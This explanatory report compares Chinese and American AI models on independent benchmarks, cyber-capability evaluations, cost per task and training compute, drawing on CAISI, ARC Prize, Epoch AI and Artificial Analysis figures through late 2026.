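| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 33.3% | $0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 33.0% | $0.57 |
| R1-0528 | 21.2% | $0.05 |
| R1 (January) | 15.8% | $0.06 |

On these puzzles, R1-0528 closed only 12% of the gap between January's R1 and o3. It did about as well as o4-mini at low effort, which ARC Prize scored at 21%. On other tests, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's own figures show it closing between 42% and 93% of the gap, depending on the test.

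Google's models also did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores close to o3 on Epoch AI's index, solved about half as many puzzles as o3 did. So the results show an unusual strength of OpenAI's models as much as a weakness of Chinese ones. OpenAI had already worked on these puzzles for its December preview. By this test alone, o4-mini would be the only model in the table to match o3, and it was barely cheaper per puzzle.

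A year later, Chinese models scored far higher than o3. Kimi K3 reached 94.5% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026). ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) lists the July 31 version of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash at 89.0% and two cents a puzzle, a twenty-fifth of what o3 had cost. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, both models scored just over 60%, compared with 6.5% for o3.

By then the American models had moved on. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for fall 2026:

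| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

DeepSeek trails the leaders slightly on the oldest test and very far on the newest. Part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 comes from test set-ups adapted to particular models. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, still far ahead of DeepSeek's model. But V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and it beat Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, on all three tests.

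FrontierMath tests mathematics beyond school contests. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 48 unpublished research-level problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Among Chinese open-weight models, only DeepSeek V3.2 had solved any by around the end of 2025, and it solved one (Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*). These counts are small, but they look very different from the AIME results, where Chinese and Western models scored nearly the same.

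OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, including three of those 28 (11%) and five of the 20 that Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI (25%).

Kimi K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4 in July 2026, far above V3.2 but still far behind the best Western models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The same week, it became the first Chinese model to top a ranking of web-interface code based on people's preferences. Moonshot didn't run either test, so Chinese models don't always do poorly in outside testing.

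### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (released that August) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks.

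In November CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI then published these scores, in percent, alongside those of the earlier models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting real security flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
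| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school contest mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school contest mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

Opus 4 and R1-0528 both came out in May 2025. R1-0528 did better on the science questions and both math tests, but trailed Opus 4 by 22 points at fixing bugs and by 31 on CVE-Bench. Which model is better depends almost entirely on how much weight each kind of task gets.

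CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits its bug-fixing score, which was just over a point higher than V3.1's, but understates its 14-point gain on CVE-Bench. K2 Thinking also beat GPT-5 on one of the math tests.

CAISI did not test o3 in either evaluation, so these results don't directly show whether a model was o3-class. GPT-5 is a stricter standard, since it scores 2.7 points above o3 on Epoch AI's index. K2 Thinking could trail GPT-5 and still be close to o3, though its weakness on cyber tasks is a reason to doubt that it is.

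### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, gives the sharpest contrast between a maker's tests and someone else's. By DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
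|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting software tools in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Colored-grid puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
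| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three math tests and trailed it by 16 or 17 points on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI combined such results using the simple item response formula, scaled so that 400 more points mean about ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. CAISI calculated the lag of eight months by finding when the leading American models had been at V4 Pro's level.

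V4 Pro seems to trail GPT-5.5 at least partly because it struggles with long tasks in which the model has to act, check the result and try something else. Memorizing the public tests could explain why the gap is 7 points on the public software test and 34 on the secret one, but not why it is 39 points on the hacking challenges, which are also public.

The near-parity in mathematics also means less than it seems to, because SMT 2025 is too easy to show whether two strong models are equal. CAISI's more precise scores on it are 95.7% for V4 Pro and 98.7% for GPT-5.5, which are odds of a correct answer of about 22 to 1 and 76 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore 3.4 times better, compared with 4.4 times better on ARC-AGI-2, where the gap is 33 points. But the SMT gap is fewer than two problems out of 58, which could easily be luck.

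### Private tests against public ones

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar pattern across the field, with the best open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on eight private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. For the period since mid-2024, the gaps were about the same when counting only Chinese open-weight models.

The method sets score thresholds, usually one every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

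Some of the extra lag on private tests may be an artifact of testing conditions. Testers often run Chinese models through an outside host to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the semi-private status of ARC's puzzles could also have raised the scores of closed models. When CAISI tested V4 Pro, it avoided the hosting problem by running the model on cloud hardware it controlled.

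Newer tests don't all put Chinese models far behind. On *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 38.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 30.3%. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 21.4% and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scores 20.3%, both close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 22.9%. Two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and V4 Pro, score 13.4% and 6.9%. The gap between the best and worst of these Chinese models is about as large as the gap between the best of them and Gemini.

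### Kimi K3's cyber scores

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

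The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11.

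The two institutes called these results preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so the scores measure capability, and the public versions may refuse some of the same tasks.

The comparison also uses very recent American models. Earlier that month, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier one, but K3 was much closer to the American models of a few months before.

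### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI has a reason to find a large gap between American and Chinese models. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

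But other evaluators have found gaps of a similar size. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran 70 narrow cyber tests and placed GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6. CAISI's own cyber tests gave the same match. UK AISI also placed V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. UK AISI and CAISI work together, so their results are not fully independent. But CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese labs. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

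PortBench's secrecy is a harder problem, because outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or whether its scoring favors some models. But if CAISI published the tasks, labs could train on them and the test would lose its purpose. Even without PortBench, the public hacking challenges still show a large gap.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks matters more. It committed to its suite before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it could not drop the tests on which the model did well, but that doesn't make the suite neutral. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it counts as much as the three math tests together. When CAISI contrasted its results with DeepSeek's, it also included only those of its own benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, although the eight-month estimate uses all of them.

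GLM-5.2 shows how sensitive such an estimate can be. It scored within about two points of V4 Pro on all seven software, science and math tests, and seven points higher on the hacking challenges. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is four months newer than GPT-5, the match for V4 Pro. Some of that four-month difference may come from a change of tests, since the GLM-5.2 results add ExploitBench and leave out ARC-AGI-2. "Eight months" is therefore better read as "well over half a year".

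CAISI could also have got low scores by running the models badly. To guard against this, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 Pro and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was working properly on question-and-answer tests, but weaker evidence for the software and hacking tasks. On those tasks, every model used the same standard agent program with a token limit, and a developer might get higher scores with its own tools. Prompts can also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the math tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

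### Do American labs inflate their scores as much?

American labs seem to exaggerate their scores about as much as Chinese labs do on tests that both the lab and an outsider have run. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research program SPAR, compares 194 pairs of lab and outside scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The labs' own scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

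The difference between American and Chinese labs was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). If the two groups exaggerated equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 29% of the time. A sample this size could still miss a modest difference.

CAISI measured lower scores than the developers reported for both a Chinese and an American model. R1-0528 scored 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points below DeepSeek's figure, though CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. gpt-oss scored 71.2% on GPQA, while OpenAI reports 80.1% for the larger version at high effort. A lower effort setting in CAISI's test could explain the gap.

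SPAR's comparison can reveal that a lab used generous settings, but not that its model memorized a public test, because an outsider who runs the same test gets the same inflated score. It also doesn't account for which tests a lab chooses to publish. DeepSeek's GPQA score for V4 Pro was accurate, but the model looked six months more advanced on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected than on those CAISI selected.

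Chinese open-weight models lag closed American ones by longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate the Chinese models' ability more. Memorized answers probably explain only part of the difference, because private tests also tend to be newer and harder and leave more room for a gap to show.

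## Are Chinese reasoning models cheaper to use?

Chinese reasoning models have often cost less per task than American models of similar ability, but list prices exaggerate the saving. When DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, its output tokens were 18 times cheaper than o3's, but the model was only about nine times cheaper to run on the same tests. The advantage has also shrunk among the strongest models. In October 2026 Moonshot gave its best model the same list price as one of OpenAI's, and in November OpenAI's new models were the cheapest way to get most of the scores worth paying for on Artificial Analysis's index.

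### From list price to cost per task

The cost of one attempt at a task has three parts:

cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Cached input is text the model processed in an earlier request. The provider keeps the intermediate results, so it can charge much less for reading the same text again. The discount matters most for agents, models that work through a job in many steps and reread the same files and instructions at each step.

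Anthropic's Mythos costs five times as much per token as the company's Opus but makes up much of the difference by solving the same problem with fewer tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*.

Because failed attempts also cost money, the cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks solved. On ARC-AGI-1, R1-0528 cost a tenth as much per attempt as o3 but solved only about a third as many puzzles. Each solved puzzle therefore cost about $0.24 with R1-0528 and $0.82 with o3, which reduces R1-0528's price advantage from ten times to about three and a half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was cheaper than both, at $0.12 per solved puzzle.

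Even this measure makes a weak model look better than it is. It is based on the assumption that another try might fix any failure, but some puzzles are beyond the model at any price.

### What the 2025 models cost to run

Artificial Analysis publishes how many tokens models use on its index, which allows a rough cost comparison. It found that R1-0528 used 99 million tokens to complete the seven tests, 40% more than the January version of R1. Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025) gave figures for several American models in *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk about the firm's data. The table multiplies each token count by the model's output price.

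| Model | Output price per million | Output tokens | Approximate cost | Compared with R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (not a reasoning model) | $8 | 7 million | $56 | 0.3 times |
| R1-0528 | $2.19 | 99 million | $217 | 1 |
| o4-mini (high) | $4.40 | 72 million | $317 | 1.5 times |
| o3 after the price cut | $8 | Under 50 million | Under $400 | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $10 | 130 million | $1,300 | 6 times |
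| o3 at launch | $40 | Under 50 million | Under $2,000 | 9 times |

The calculation treats every token as output and ignores the cost of reading the questions, which is small when the questions are short. The o3 rows instead derive the token count from the cost, because Hill-Smith and Cameron reported that o3 cost almost $2,000 to run but didn't give its token count. At $40 per million tokens, that is at most 50 million tokens. They must have used the launch price, because at $8 the same bill would mean 250 million tokens, nearly twice as many as Gemini used. OpenAI later cut both input and output prices by 80%, so the same run would then have cost just under $400.

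R1-0528 was therefore the cheapest of these reasoning models. Its advantage over Gemini was larger than list prices implied, because Gemini generated more tokens. Its advantage over OpenAI's models was smaller. o4-mini cost twice as much per output token but only about one and a half times as much to run, and it scored slightly higher on the index. After June, o3 cost less than twice as much to run as R1-0528.

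Price per token is a poor guide to what a model costs to run. After o3's price was cut, it had the same price per token as GPT-4.1, but it cost about seven times as much to run because its reasoning used extra tokens.

### CAISI's two cost comparisons

CAISI has twice compared the cost of using DeepSeek's and American models, with opposite results. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 while performing at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

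CAISI summarized this as DeepSeek's models costing more than "comparable U.S. models", but the figure comes from a comparison with one U.S. model. CAISI also tested GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, but its announcement gives no cost comparison for either. Choosing a small, cheap model for the comparison is reasonable, since a buyer trying to save money would look for one. The result supports the claim that an American company sold a cheaper alternative to V3.1, but not a claim about American models in general.

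The second comparison, from May 2026, is easier to check because CAISI explained how it chose the American model. It excluded models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

This way of choosing a rival could have favored either side. It set V4 Pro against a cheap American model, which makes V4 Pro's five wins out of seven more impressive. But CAISI filtered on public benchmarks, where V4 Pro does better than on private ones, so it may have removed American models that were as good as V4 Pro on unfamiliar work. It also filtered by price per token, so it could have excluded a model that had expensive tokens but used few of them, a mistake that comparing the cost of whole tasks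 should avoid.

The prices CAISI used help explain the spread:

| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output. A job with long new documents and short answers would be cheaper with GPT-5.4 mini, while an agent rereading the same files would be cheaper with V4 Pro. For short questions with equally long answers, V4 Pro would be about 23% cheaper, so the larger differences must come from caching or from one model using more tokens.

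CAISI's cost comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. This prevents a model from looking cheaper because it gave up early, but it leaves out the money spent on failures. CAISI also excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, and V4 Pro did badly on both compared with the leading American models.

DeepSeek then cut its prices, which made CAISI's result out of date. ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* shows that by late August V4 Pro cost $0.435 for input, $0.87 for output and $0.003625 for cached input, exactly a quarter of the prices CAISI used. If the models still used the same number of tokens and GPT-5.4 mini's price had not changed, V4 Pro would have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks, by 65% to 88%. With V4 Pro at the new price, GPT-5.4 mini might not have passed CAISI's filter, because its output tokens cost five times as much as V4 Pro's.

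### The price war of July 2026

OpenAI responded to cheap Chinese models by cutting prices on July 30, 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its three GPT-5.6 models, had been on sale for three weeks when its price fell 80% to $0.20/$1.20, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The price of the mid-sized model, Terra, fell 20% to $2/$12, and the price of the largest, Sol, stayed the same.

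DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash the next day, priced at $0.14/$0.28. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 50 on its index, one point below Luna at maximum effort, and put its cost per task about 60% below Luna's, even after OpenAI's price cut. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives Artificial Analysis's figure for V4 Flash as about 3 cents per task, which would put Luna at 7 or 8 cents. More capable models cost far more per task, at 86 cents for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

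Those figures must be costs per task, although The Next Web describes them as the cost of running the whole set of tests. V4 Flash generated about 206 million output tokens in the full run, which comes to $58 at $0.28 per million.

Much of V4 Flash's advantage over Luna comes from caching. DeepSeek takes 98% off its input price for cached text, while most of the industry takes off 90%. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls to the model, a number Hill-Smith and Cameron treat as plausible, and on each call reads the same 50,000 tokens of code and instructions and writes 1,000 new ones. That is 1.5 million input tokens, of which 1.45 million can come from the cache, and 30,000 output tokens. The table assumes that Luna has the usual 90% discount and ignores the agent rereading its own earlier output. It also includes V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in September.

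| Model | List price | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14/$0.28 | 21.8 cents | 1.9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15/$0.60 | 24.3 cents | 3.0 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30/$1.20 | 48.6 cents | 6.0 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | 33.6 cents | 7.5 cents |

V4 Flash is about a third cheaper than Luna without caching and almost four times cheaper with it. At peak hours, caching also changes whether Luna or V4.1 Flash is cheaper. A company that sends a different document every time benefits little from caching, so which model is cheaper can depend on the customer.

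V4.1 Flash also cost more than V4 Flash. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that DeepSeek charges double at peak hours. Off-peak, V4.1 Flash's output tokens cost about twice as much as V4 Flash's. At peak hours they cost more than four times as much, the same as Luna's. The newer model is more capable, but its price shows that a new Chinese release is not always cheaper than the last.

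By July 2026, developers were already choosing models on price. The five most-used models that month on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The ranking is good evidence that many developers found these models cheap enough to use heavily. But it is a poor guide to cost per task, because OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, and a model that writes more to do the same job ranks higher.

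### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.2

The gap in list price between the strongest Chinese and American models has narrowed. In January 2025, o1 cost 27 times as much as R1. On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2/$10, which matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot's K2 Thinking had cost about $0.60/$2.50 a year earlier, so the company's top price per output token had roughly quadrupled.

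Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses a lot of tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it generated 150 million on the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, and cost $2.11 per task. That made it the 85th cheapest of 113 models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra partly offsets its high price by using fewer tokens. Its list price of $10/$50 is five times Kimi K3.1 Pro's, but its cost per task at maximum effort, $6.24, is about three times as high. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model output 54 million tokens, below the median for its class. The two models' costs per task come from different versions of the index with different tests, so the threefold gap is a rough guide.

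Astra's results also show how much of the cost depends on the effort setting:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens | Output cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 million | $2,715 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | $1,615 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | $1,280 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | $910 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | $515 |

Going from maximum to high effort lowers the score by two points and cuts the cost by more than half. So if an American model would match a Chinese rival's score at a lower setting, using its most expensive setting in the comparison can make the rival look like a better bargain than it is.

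Artificial Analysis plots every model and effort level by score and cost per task, then draws a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the ones that no other beats on both. If one model scores 50 at 3 cents and another scores 51 at 7 cents, both are on the line, because the second costs more but scores higher. A model that scores 50 at 10 cents is not on the line, because the second model scores higher and costs less.

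DeepSeek's V4 Flash was on the frontier when it came out in July. By September 4, Artificial Analysis had revised its tests and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and China's Z.ai shared the frontier (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and on November 17 Artificial Analysis reported that the two models made up most of the frontier.

So over most of the range where a higher score cost more, an OpenAI model was the cheapest way to get a given score. But even a tiny price difference can keep a model off the frontier. A Chinese model that costs a cent more than an OpenAI model with the same score isn't on it, though few customers would notice the difference. The frontier also changes with every major release, and it changed hands at least twice between July and November.

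### Why the prices differ

V4 Flash is cheaper than R1 partly because it has fewer active parameters. Both models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small share of the parameters, called the active parameters, process each token. Computation per token is roughly proportional to their number. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and V4 Flash has 13 billion, so V4 Flash needs about a third of the computation per token. But its output price is about an eighth of R1's, so something else also made it cheaper.

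Better software and hardware probably account for some of the rest. Hill-Smith and Cameron list newer chips, more efficient code and speculative decoding. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains that in speculative decoding, a small draft module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. DeepSeek supplies such a module with V4 Flash. It also designed V4.1 Flash to reread long texts cheaply, according to Franzen, so at least part of that model's large cache discount reflects lower costs.

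Such improvements reduce prices everywhere. Hill-Smith and Cameron found that the cost of GPT-4-level performance fell more than a hundredfold in about two years. A lab in any country that matches a rival's model six months later should be able to charge less than the rival did at launch, so a fair comparison uses both labs' prices on the same day.

The profit margin is harder to determine. OpenAI credited its July price cuts to efficiency. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cut the cost of serving the model by 20% by rewriting low-level code, and had run experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. These two gains reduce costs by about 30% if they are separate and both apply fully. OpenAI listed other improvements too, but efficiency alone does not easily explain an 80% price cut three weeks after launch.

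The pattern of cuts also suggests that Chinese competition influenced OpenAI's prices. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, although better serving software would presumably help all three. The deepest cut was in the part of the market where Chinese models were strongest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* noted that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Anthropic kept its premium prices, but Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI expects enough usage that it does "not need to be a gigantically high-margin business", as quoted in Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

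Competition among hosts limits the margin on open-weight models more directly. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 companies that sold access to V4.1 Flash in October 2026. Morph charged $0.023/$0.424, below DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.15/$0.60, but more than three times as much as DeepSeek for cached input. So the example agent making 30 calls would cost 2.8 cents with Morph and 3.0 cents with DeepSeek.

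As with R1-0528, the hosts' prices are the best evidence on whether DeepSeek sells below cost. At least one host roughly matches DeepSeek's prices, which suggests that DeepSeek isn't selling far below cost, though a host might take a loss for a while to win customers. DeepSeek denies losing money on its prices. The Next Web suggested that DeepSeek's first outside funding, of more than $7 billion, gives it room to subsidize them, but that isn't evidence that it does. Moonshot's prices are now high enough that subsidy is a less obvious explanation.

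### The cheapest match for o3

The cheapest well-documented models at o3's level are DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.14/$0.28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.20/$1.20. OpenAI still sells o3 at $2/$8, according to Artificial Analysis' *o3*. Artificial Analysis no longer gives o3 an index score, so comparisons with it have to rely on individual tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | o3 | V4 Flash (July 2026) |
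|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 83.3% | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 20.2% | 37% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 41% | 50% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 69.3% | 66% |

The first two o3 scores are OpenAI's own, and the other two are Artificial Analysis's, as copied by Design for Online's *OpenAI*. V4 Flash is clearly ahead of o3 on three tests and slightly behind on the fourth. It also solved far more of ARC Prize's puzzles than o3. Luna scores a point higher than V4 Flash on Artificial Analysis's index, so it very probably matches o3 too. OpenAI similarly describes Luna as comparable to the frontier models of a year earlier, at about 6% of their cost per task.

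At the end of January 2026, no model that matched o3's ECI score sold for a sixteenth of o3's launch price or less. By the end of July, DeepSeek and OpenAI both sold models at that price that almost certainly matched o3's score, and DeepSeek seems to have done so first. It released its first V4 models on April 24, with V4 Flash already at its current price (DeepSeek, 2026). The gains that Artificial Analysis reported for the July update imply that the April version of V4 Flash scored about 90% on GPQA Diamond, 32% on Humanity's Last Exam, 45% on SciCode and 63% on AA-LCR. Those scores are higher than o3's on three of the four tests, and DeepSeek released that version three months before OpenAI cut Luna's price.

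V4 Flash is also cheaper than Luna at maximum effort, at about 3 cents a task against 7 or 8. At low effort, Luna costs 1 cent a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, but its score at that setting may fall below o3's. V4 Flash accepts only text, while o3 could also take images. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash accepts images too, but at peak hours its output costs as much as Luna's and its new input costs 50% more.

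## How did Chinese labs train strong models with less compute?

Chinese labs have saved compute mainly by building large models that use only a small share of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek trained V3, the language model R1 is built on, in about a tenth of the chip time that Meta spent on a model of similar or lower ability. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5% more chip time. But American labs can use the same methods, and some of those labs invented the most important ones. So efficiency helps explain how Chinese labs stay within a year of the leaders, but it gives them no obvious way to overtake.

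### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The widely quoted cost of training V3 is rounded from $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks this down by stage in GPU hours. Each GPU hour is one hour of use of a single H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
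| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s and calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The total therefore estimates what renting the chips would have cost, not what DeepSeek spent.

A rough formula shows whether the hours are believable. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to run the model forward and four to work out how to change each parameter. In a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. V3 has 37 billion of them and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

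training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

V3's training computation, spread over the 2.664 million H800 hours DeepSeek reported, averages about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision. Large training runs commonly reach that share, so DeepSeek would not have needed extra, undisclosed chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

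*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips to train, about 11 times V3's total chip-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, also about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Both models learned from roughly 15 trillion tokens, so V3's smaller number of active parameters can account for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours.

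### What reasoning added to the bill

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives the figure as $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

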